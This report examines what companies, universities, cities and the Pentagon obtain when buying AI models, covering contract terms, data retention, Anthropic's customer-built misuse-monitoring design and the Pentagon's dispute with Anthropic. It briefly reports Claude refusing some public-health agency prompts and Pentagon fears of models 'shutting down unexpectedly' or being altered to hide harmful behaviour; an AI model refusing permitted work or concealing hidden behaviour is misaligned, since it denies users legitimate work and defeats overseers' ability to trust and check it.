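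Allegheny's openness also makes it hard to compare how many mistakes each agency made. We know about its faulty scores, changing data and corrected accuracy figure largely because the county and outside researchers published them. Walker, who cancelled the Illinois contract, still thought predictive analytics was a good tool and praised Allegheny's transparency. She told Hurley that transparency "isn't often your friend", because an agency will make mistakes and have to change things in public.

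## What terms do companies and universities obtain from AI vendors?

Allegheny owned its model, so it could rebuild it. Companies and universities mostly rent general-purpose language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and any negotiation starts from the vendor's public standard contract. By late 2026, these contracts gave every business customer some of the protections that cities have had to fight for, but left out others almost entirely.

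### What any business customer gets

AI vendors' terms protect customers best against the use of their data for training. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training models on a business customer's inputs or on the outputs it receives. OpenAI's Services Agreement bars OpenAI from using customers' content to improve its products unless they explicitly agree. Under both agreements, the customer owns the outputs. A two-person firm gets these protections by accepting the standard terms, whereas Idaho Falls had to have its lawyers negotiate a training ban with Flock.

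The ban covers business accounts only. Anthropic has separate terms for its consumer products, so an employer's contract does not cover a client's file that an employee pastes into a personal account. A business can also give up the protection by switching on "Development Partner Mode", which lets Anthropic train on the business's data under its *Service Specific Terms*.

The vendors promise much less about quality. OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation, but neither vendor promises accurate outputs, and both make customers responsible for judging whether an output suits their purpose. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make customers responsible for supervising AI agents, which includes setting suitable limits and reviewing what the agents do. Customers are therefore responsible for work that needs in-house experts, even if they have none.

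Both vendors also limit their liability, with a few exceptions, to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a company pays $60,000 a year and a data leak costs it $2 million, it can normally recover $60,000 at most. Both vendors promise to cover a customer when a third party sues it claiming that an output infringes copyright, and the cap doesn't apply to those claims. But OpenAI withdraws this cover if the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant citation, filtering or safety features. A company whose staff don't know about those features could lose the protection without noticing.

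### Notice and audits

Under its agreement, OpenAI must email customers if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to give notice that it is leaving. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found the same five-day limit in the version dated January 2026. This is narrower than a general duty to announce changes, which Facchini looked for and didn't find. If a model starts making a new kind of mistake, OpenAI may not consider that a loss of functionality.

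Five days is little time to judge an update unless the buyer already has tests to rerun. The buyer's lawyer should also confirm in advance that leaving after a downgrade counts as ending the agreement "for cause". Otherwise, any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment becomes due immediately when the agreement ends.

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page listed six months as the usual minimum notice before the company retired a public model. A year later, the minimum was 60 days. Anthropic can also change its commercial terms or end the contract on 30 days' notice.

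Some changes become known only because users notice them. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with invisible safeguards that restricted its use for developing frontier language models. After complaints, the company made them visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The affected users were AI developers, who are unusually well placed to notice such restrictions, and their expertise helped them through public pressure rather than a contract.

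Audit rights are limited too. Customers can ask OpenAI for a copy of its latest independent security audit once a year. Under OpenAI's (2025) data processing addendum, which took effect in January 2026, they can also carry out their own audit at their own expense, but no more than once a year and only as far as data protection law requires. Where the law allows, OpenAI can offer a summary of existing audit reports instead. A data agreement with OpenAI posted by Stack AI, a software company, also limits audits to those the law requires.

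These audits check how the vendor handles personal data, not how accurate or biased its model is. Their results also count as OpenAI's confidential information, so a customer could not publish them the way Michigan's researchers published their tests of Epic's sepsis model.

### Terms that need the vendor's approval

The most valuable term that vendors give only some customers is zero data retention, under which the vendor keeps no copy of prompts or answers after processing them. Vendors otherwise keep some of this material to detect misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days when customers use its API, the interface a company's own software uses to send requests to a model.

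Customers have to apply for zero retention. OpenAI requires them to get prior approval and accept extra conditions, and they become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. At Anthropic, the account team submits a request and the company confirms whether the customer is eligible. Anthropic has excluded several products from these arrangements "unless explicitly agreed otherwise", so some exceptions are negotiable. The published conditions concern the customer's obligations more than its engineers' skill.

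IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that sells AI advice to life-science companies, reports in *Zero Data Retention in AI* that Google and Microsoft also offer some form of zero data retention, ranging from a setting that customers can change themselves to a contract amendment.

The terms available therefore depend on the kind of customer:

| Term | Any business customer | Customers that qualify, pay or negotiate |
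|---|---|---|
| Training on customer data | Only if the customer agrees | The same |
| Retention | Up to 30 days in OpenAI's API logs, and at least 30 days for Anthropic's strongest models | Zero retention, or storage in the customer's own cloud account |
| Where OpenAI stores data | OpenAI's usual locations | A chosen region, at 10% extra for newer models |
| Liability | Capped at 12 months' fees, with exceptions | A higher cap, if the vendor agrees |
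| Patient records | Not allowed under the basic agreements | Allowed after signing a health care addendum |

A buyer can get several of these terms without leverage or experts. Storage in a chosen region has a list price, though OpenAI decides who is eligible. The health care addendum is the best example of a term that buyers get because of the law, since US health privacy law requires a contract between a hospital or clinic and any supplier that handles its patient records. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, eligible organisations can accept a standard version online, and the settings take effect within an hour. Those that want a different version have to contact the sales team.

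A buyer's legal status can also change the contract's wording. OpenAI's online agreement states that a customer who uses another company's service through ChatGPT agrees to that company's terms. The version for US public bodies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft omits this sentence for every buyer.

Clients come closest to being rewarded for expertise when a vendor gives them access to a different product. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic limits its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. But the vendor selects these customers for the work they do, and it can suspend their access.

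### Zero retention with holes in it

A company can obtain zero retention and still have its data stored, because the promise doesn't cover every feature. When programmers upload a document through Anthropic's file service, Anthropic keeps it until someone deletes it or it expires. When they send a large batch of requests for overnight processing, Anthropic keeps the data for 29 days. Newer versions of its tool for fetching web pages aren't covered unless a programmer changes one setting. OpenAI also keeps conversations saved through its conversation storage service until someone deletes them.

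Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its software to block features that a zero-retention agreement doesn't cover. A programmer at a bank with such an agreement could therefore send client files to a feature that stores them and see no sign of a problem. The software usually does reject such requests from organisations with the health care settings switched on, so a clinic without engineers has a safeguard that the bank has to provide itself.

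Technical expertise matters more for this clause than for any of the standard ones. Two companies can have identical agreements, but only the one whose engineers have read the list of exceptions gets what the clause appears to offer. The lawyers who negotiated the other company's agreement may never learn that it isn't getting the same benefit.

Some exceptions are beyond any customer's control. Anthropic may keep sessions that it has flagged for breaking its usage policy for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they are flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, and US law requires it to report such material.

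### How corporate customers changed a retention rule

Negotiated contracts rarely become public. OpenAI's standard agreement bars both sides from making public statements about it without written permission. US securities rules require listed companies to file contracts that are material to their business, but companies can black out sensitive parts, and an ordinary chatbot subscription is seldom material. Filed contracts are therefore mostly unusual ones, such as large partnerships. The best-documented negotiation between an AI vendor and its corporate customers concerns a rule that applies to many contracts.

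On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for all users of Claude Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability. It argued that attackers can spread misuse over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern. The rule also applied to customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's service terms state that the rule overrides any zero-retention promise a customer already has, so even companies that had negotiated well could keep such promises only for older models.

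The next day, Microsoft was reported to be limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. Other customers, especially in regulated industries, told Anthropic they found it difficult to use models with data retention.

At the end of August, Anthropic announced a different design, which it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The 30-day period remains, but customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still look for signs of serious misuse. They send warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, though the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

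Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Eight of the center's members helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what the automated review could see, and when a person could look. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, as saying "We helped shape these safeguards because our industry needs them".

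The vendor rebuilt part of its monitoring system, which is good evidence that buyers can change more than a contract clause. However, the account comes from Anthropic and from customers it chose to quote. Anthropic's standard terms ask customers to consider in good faith any request for a quotation from an executive, so their praise is weak evidence of how much influence they had.

#### Competition between vendors

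Anthropic also faced competition from OpenAI. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and presented it as a way to keep offering zero retention. It noted that some other providers had begun requiring customers to let them keep sensitive content.

Reuters reported Anthropic's plans a day later, citing a source who said the company had been working on them for months with over 100 customers, including Salesforce. OpenAI's announcement therefore can't have started the work, though the risk of losing customers to OpenAI may have. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presents the change as a retreat after customer pushback. This slightly overstates the change, because the data still has to be stored somewhere for 30 days.

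OpenAI has kept some freedom to do what Anthropic did. It can tell particular customers in writing that a model is no longer available to them with zero retention. It then stores their content encrypted and excludes it from human review unless the law requires such review. It can also keep content that its systems flag, and have people read it, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

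#### Who benefits from the new design

Not every customer gets the new terms. Anthropic introduced the system in phases, and applying for its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* does not guarantee access. While they wait, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company may change or withdraw this arrangement. The 30-day rule applies to all other customers.

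Customers also need technical staff to set up the storage, manage the keys and investigate warnings. Customers who choose to hold the key lose a feature that developers use to get answers in a fixed format from the strongest models, and they cannot submit new batches of requests. OpenAI's version also requires customers to configure their own storage and meet other technical conditions. Small firms without the staff may benefit indirectly, since some companies that build products on Claude can offer zero retention to their own eligible business customers.

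In *Negotiating Cloud Contracts*, Hon, Millard and Walden (2012) found something similar in the early years of cloud computing. They interviewed cloud providers, customers and others in the market about requests to change standard terms. The parties argued most about liability, service levels, data protection and security, termination, the provider's freedom to change the service, and intellectual property. Nearly all of these remain contentious in AI contracts. Hon and colleagues expected changes won in large deals to spread to everyone else's terms. Anthropic has extended its new design only to customers it considers eligible.

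### Banks: experts, size or the regulator?

Banks have had to employ people who check models since long before chatbots. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The agencies told banks to validate the models they used, including those they bought. A bank was to ask the vendor for evidence of how it had developed and tested the product, then compare the product's results with actual outcomes.

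The regulators accepted that a vendor might not reveal its code, in which case a bank could rely more on testing how outputs responded to changed inputs and on comparing the product with other models. The guidance also advised banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible in case the vendor went out of business or either side ended the contract. A bank that did this would be close to the "intelligent customer" that British nuclear inspectors look for. But the guidance was written for credit and trading models with a few dozen inputs, and a language model that accepts any text is much harder to validate.

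A firm that is required to understand a model may still not understand it. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. Firms reported understanding third-party models less well than their own. The survey measures how confident firms felt, and a firm with good experts may be more willing to admit that it doesn't understand a product.

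Even the largest buyers struggle to fix problems one contract at a time. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter asking the bank's suppliers to put security ahead of releasing features quickly. He was concerned with online software in general, where thousands of companies depend on the same few services. JPMorgan is the largest US bank and employs thousands of engineers, so it can demand a great deal in private. His public appeal suggests that he wanted some changes in how vendors build products for all their customers, which JPMorgan's own contracts would do little to bring about.

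Much of the demand in the retention dispute came from regulation. Many customers told Anthropic that rules restricted who could see certain information, such as legally privileged documents, so they needed their own cleared staff to review the warnings. Like the commitments Muthoo describes, such rules also make a bank's refusal more believable.

Anthropic probably listened because of its customers' size. Its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Losing those customers, or being shut out of their most sensitive work, would have cost it far more than losing a few hundred small firms. But its partners also include smaller software companies such as Factory and Rogo. These firms are highly technical, though they also bring Anthropic business by selling products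 built on Claude to other companies.

The security experts' contribution is easiest to see in the design. Somebody had to propose that a vendor could detect misuse in data it doesn't hold, and work out which party should have the keys. A bank with only lawyers could have refused the 30-day rule but would have had more trouble describing an acceptable alternative. We can't say how much of the solution came from the customers, since OpenAI arrived at a similar one and Anthropic's engineers could have thought of it themselves.

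The banks' influence also had limits. They have some of the best-staffed risk departments in the world, and they changed who could see their data, but Anthropic states that the new controls don't change how its models behave. The published design doesn't cover accuracy on a bank's own tasks or notice before a model changes, both of which matter for validation. The standard terms still leave the banks to test the model themselves.

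### Two universities

Universities can buy the same services as companies. In February 2025 California State University announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. The contract cost about $17 million for 18 months. The university's size brought the price down to a little under $2 per person per month, compared with $20 for an individual subscription at the time.

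Size may also have brought better clauses, but this is harder to tell because ChatGPT Edu gives several useful ones to universities of any size. OpenAI treats Edu customers like large companies for copyright claims. It also lets a university's administrators decide how long it keeps their users' content, and removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. Administrators need only a policy and access to the settings to control how long content is kept. But the university can't decide when OpenAI replaces the model, so an assignment that a lecturer designed around one version may work differently the next term.

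The University of California San Diego instead runs its assistant, TritonGPT, on open-weight models at its own supercomputer centre. The university doesn't need a vendor's approval for zero retention, and it decides when the model changes. But it has also taken on work that California State pays OpenAI to do, such as keeping the servers secure, and it probably has no vendor to defend it if an output infringes copyright.

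Running the platform doesn't give the university full control either. It can adjust an open-weight model, but the developer chose the training data. The university would struggle to find out what that data included, so on this question it is no better off than the cities whose vendors refused to answer.

The comparison also can't show what expertise achieves by itself, because UC San Diego already had both a supercomputer centre and people who knew how to run large machines. Few universities could afford to create these for a chatbot. A small college could rent a server and run the same open-weight model, but it would still need someone to do the ongoing work of maintaining it and checking its answers.

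## What happens when an expert buyer wants fewer limits on an AI system?

Most of the buyers described so far wanted more protection than their vendors offered. The Pentagon, which has more money and legal power than any of them, wanted a vendor to remove limits.

The Pentagon also has its own experts. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CDAO (2025) presented them as a way to draw on the companies' talent as well as their technology. The Pentagon can test the strongest models, but it relies on companies like these to build them.

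### From a usage policy to a ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes most of these events in a section of facts that the two sides largely accept. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its ordinary one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

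In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace the restrictions with a right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger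 to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. GSA suspended Claude on USAi immediately.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That day the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here", but the two sides didn't reach a deal.

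### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. They disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk and about why the Pentagon had acted:

| | Federal court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
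| Who can be a risk | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, describes the appeals ruling in detail. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California result because the 2010 law has a narrower definition. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions.

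The administration was also split over Anthropic three weeks before the appeals ruling, according to Curi (2026) in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's ban remains in force in the meantime.

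Neither ruling forces the Pentagon to buy Claude. The California judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the department is free to choose its vendors. The case concerns what a buyer may do to a vendor beyond declining to buy from it.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes excerpts of the contract. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the limits come after that:

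| | Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Who runs the safeguards | The vendor trains the model, but cannot change it after delivery | The vendor runs and updates them throughout |
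| Who can check the use | The Pentagon. Anthropic can't see the prompts | OpenAI says that it can verify compliance independently |

The main difference is that OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on rules the government makes. If the Pentagon's policy didn't require human control in some case, this clause wouldn't either. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes can't loosen it. The wording supports this for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, but the broader phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date.

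OpenAI relies more on its technical arrangements. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons. That argument holds as long as such a weapon needs the model on board. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the department, and OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it.

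The surveillance limit became stronger after the deal. On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording that covers the use of personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The Pentagon accepted this named limit on surveillance from OpenAI a day before it formally designated another vendor that had insisted on one.

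Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said xAI had accepted the same terms as OpenAI and Anthropic had rejected them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic could not reach such a deal. The California order quotes an internal memo, published by The Information, in which Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so neither is a neutral judge of the other's contract.

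OpenAI's limits may be weaker than Anthropic's on paper but stronger in practice. Anthropic's ban was absolute, but the company had no technical means to enforce it or see whether the Pentagon complied. OpenAI accepted looser wording but kept the means to monitor use. No outsider has tested whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a forbidden use or whether its staff would feel able to object.

### Who should decide what the military may do with AI?

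The government's basic argument is that voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. If twenty vendors each had their own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to know all of them.

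Another argument for fewer limits is reliability. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which would be impractical during an operation. The Pentagon also cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The appeals court took the concern seriously. Reuters quoted its reference to "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

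Each of these examples has an answer. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of one built for government, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The request for real-time approval would have applied only to the two forbidden uses. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department didn't want to do either, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits should rarely have got in its way, although a commander might still worry about borderline cases.

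Anthropic argued instead from what it knew about its product. Amodei wrote that the limits were based on how the models behave and where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in its operations. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, it argued that AI had made new things possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, it might be legal to buy a set of location data and a set of shopping records, but nobody in Congress had considered a model combining thousands of such sets into a profile of every resident.

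The "all lawful uses" standard is therefore less neutral than it sounds. When a law is out of date, the standard permits things that no elected body chose to allow. But a company's policy is a weak substitute for a law. Anthropic had already loosened most of its restrictions for the military and could drop the other two at any time. Its refusal also didn't keep AI out of the Pentagon, because OpenAI signed within a day. A vendor's limits protect the public only if its competitors keep similar ones or a law binds them all.

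In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate case for the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. That objection is a good reason to choose another vendor, but a much weaker reason to stop a company from selling to other customers, which is what Hegseth's first order tried to do.

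Judge Henderson worried that the next vendor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, also thinks the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). A later secretary who wanted stricter safeguards could use the same power against a vendor that refused to allow safety tests.

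### What the Pentagon's experts contributed

Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use", whatever the system did. The phrase is legal language, and demanding it didn't require engineers.

Engineers did matter to the arrangement the Pentagon already had. Before the department used a new Claude model, its staff and outside cloud companies tested the model with prompts that imitated real tasks. Anthropic answered questions and responded to feedback but didn't run or supervise the tests. After deployment, Anthropic couldn't see, alter or shut down the model, and could replace it only after the department tested and approved a new one. Few customers have that much control over when their model changes.

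But the officials who designated Anthropic made little use of this expertise. Their only analysis was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later abandoned this claim, and the California court attributed it to a "core misunderstanding" of the technology. Michael dated the memo one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and the official record of the decision doesn't discuss the department's own tests. The rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said his office had taken over that work because of its expertise.

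An institution can therefore employ people who understand an AI system and still make its most important decision about it without them. In some of the cities, reviewers saw problems but couldn't stop a purchase. In this case, what the experts knew would have been an argument against the ban, or at least against the first reason for it.

The Pentagon's remaining argument, that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version of Claude, was stronger. The appeals court pointed out that the department would need new versions because it could not keep using models "trapped in amber". Testers can easily miss a flaw that appears only in situations they didn't think to try. But the Pentagon conceded that this risk was no greater with Claude than with any other "black box" model, and OpenAI can even update its safeguards while the Pentagon is using the system. The worry about tampering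 therefore explains the choice between the two vendors only if the Pentagon trusted Anthropic less, and the courts disagreed about the source of that distrust.

Competition among vendors probably helped the Pentagon more than its engineers did. Hegseth could set a three-day deadline because he had other suppliers, and one of them signed as the deadline passed. But the other suppliers weren't perfect substitutes for Anthropic. In April, about six weeks after the ban, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, and according to news reports the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

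The Pentagon's strongest pressure came from its power over Anthropic's other customers. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than 100 corporate customers asked the company what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. No private buyer could apply that kind of pressure. The government admitted that no law authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the Pentagon got the terms it wanted by switching vendors.

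### Control for the buyer and safety for everyone else

The people most affected by a limit on surveillance or weapons aren't parties to the contract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing such a limit is worth 10 to the buyer, costs the vendor 2, and exposes outsiders to harm worth 30. The buyer and vendor can both gain by removing the limit and adjusting the price, even though the three groups together lose 22. A better-informed buyer is more likely to notice this opportunity. The limit stays only if a law requires it or the vendor cares about it, as Anthropic evidently did.

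Claude Gov's design involves a similar conflict. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. This suits the Pentagon because no outsider learns about its classified work, but it also means that only the Pentagon can check for its own misuse. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule created the reverse problem for its commercial customers. Under OpenAI's agreement, the Pentagon accepts more outside scrutiny in return for wider permission.

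Counting how often buyers get the clauses they ask for would measure their influence, and by that count the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" wording is a success for an expert buyer. Drawing conclusions about safety would also require recording whom each clause protects. The buyer also got its way with the ban on AI training in Idaho Falls, but that clause protects residents from a vendor, while the Pentagon's wording frees the Pentagon from a vendor's limits.

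City buyers had goals closer to those of the people their cameras recorded, partly because those people protested and could vote against the council. Americans can also vote on how their government watches them, which foreigners in a war zone cannot do, but secrecy makes it hard for Americans to know what to object to.

In-house experts can still protect outsiders if a rule gives them that job. The weapons directive cited in OpenAI's contract requires rigorous testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in realistic conditions before the Pentagon deploys them. Someone in the department has to design those tests, understand the results and be able to hold back a system that fails. A Pentagon without engineers could demand "any lawful use" just as firmly, but it would struggle to run those tests.

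## Can an institution without experts borrow them?

A buyer with no engineers can rely on experts elsewhere. A city can send vendors a questionnaire that better-staffed cities wrote, a federal agency can buy under a clause that a central office drafted, and a hospital can ask a university to test a product. In-house experts mainly help a buyer know what to ask for and monitor what it gets. Most substitutes provide some knowledge or leverage, but very few help with monitoring.

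### A questionnaire for any city

The GovAI Coalition, the network of governments that began in San José, now has more than 600 public bodies as members. It publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. A city whose staff wouldn't know what to ask can send out the form unchanged. The coalition also publishes a template vendor agreement with contract terms for AI. Unlike the FactSheet, the agreement would bind the vendor, but only if the vendor signs it, and vendors have often refused such terms when cities asked for them.

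The coalition's size gives the FactSheet a little leverage. Vendors must complete one before joining the coalition or selling to its members. But the coalition mostly checks that the form is complete, and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are good.

For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the FactSheet answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group.

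Vendors were most open about what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on that. On training data, only 7 forms got the top score, 10 got the middle score, and 22 got the lowest, for answers such as "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 forms gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure. Vendors that did give figures seldom described the test behind them. One reported 90% accuracy on internal testing, but a city can learn very little from that figure without knowing what questions the vendor asked. None of the vendors had used a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products either.

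These scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true. The two scorers were specialists in evaluating AI, and a procurement officer might well get less out of the same answers.

#### Why the answers are thin

The coalition puts completed forms in a searchable registry that works as a marketplace, so many vendors used the form as an advertisement. When asked about performance, one vendor reported a 70–90% cut in report-writing time. Some buyers wanted this kind of information. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that how the AI worked didn't matter to them, only whether it solved the problem.

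Vendors also worried that others would read the form, since public records laws can expose anything a company writes to a government. Small firms in particular feared that competitors would learn their methods. Other vendors had built their products on models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and didn't know what data had gone into those models, so neither better wording nor more leverage would have got an answer from them.

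#### An opening to a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful if buyers treat it as the start of a conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, and a city could then ask who does the reviewing, how many outputs they read and how often they change one. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it felt safe and knew the city wasn't trying to catch it out.

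The argument is plausible, but it rests on interviews. The researchers didn't follow any purchases to see whether these conversations led to better terms or products. They also volunteered with the coalition and did the study in partnership with its leaders, which may have made them readier to find a good use for the form. A city can take its first question from the FactSheet, but its own staff have to come up with the follow-up questions.

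Buyers might need less expertise if they asked vendors more specific questions. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires audits that report an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The answer has to be a number, and any buyer can compare two vendors' ratios. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that researchers examine whether requirements like this one produce better disclosures, so the idea is promising but unproven.

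### One clause for the whole government

Institutions can't make a vendor answer by sharing a form, but a very large customer might be able to. In 2026 GSA wrote a single AI clause for the contracts that other federal agencies buy through.

GSA published a first draft of its AI contract clause in March and a second in June, and received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency issued the final version at the end of September as a "deviation", which changes its purchasing rules without waiting for formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it took effect on 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts. A central clause like this would have helped the FEMA officials who had no time to negotiate a new contract.

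#### Who has to comply

The clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents, AI-enabled document tools and similar products built on large language models, when the product handles government data. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only inside its own business. The main contractor is responsible for compliance. It must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, deploy or run the model that handles the data, and it must report material violations within 72 hours.

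The GSA's AI contract clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This may be its most useful feature for a buyer without experts, because it gives some protection to officials who have never read a vendor's standard terms.

Other public bodies may be able to use it too. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined "Government" as anyone legally entitled to buy through GSA, and US law lets state and local governments buy IT through some GSA contracts. A city that did so would borrow the leverage of a much larger buyer.

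#### What changed between March and September

| Term | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI system that the contractor supplied or used to perform the contract | Language-model products that the government buys and that handle its data |
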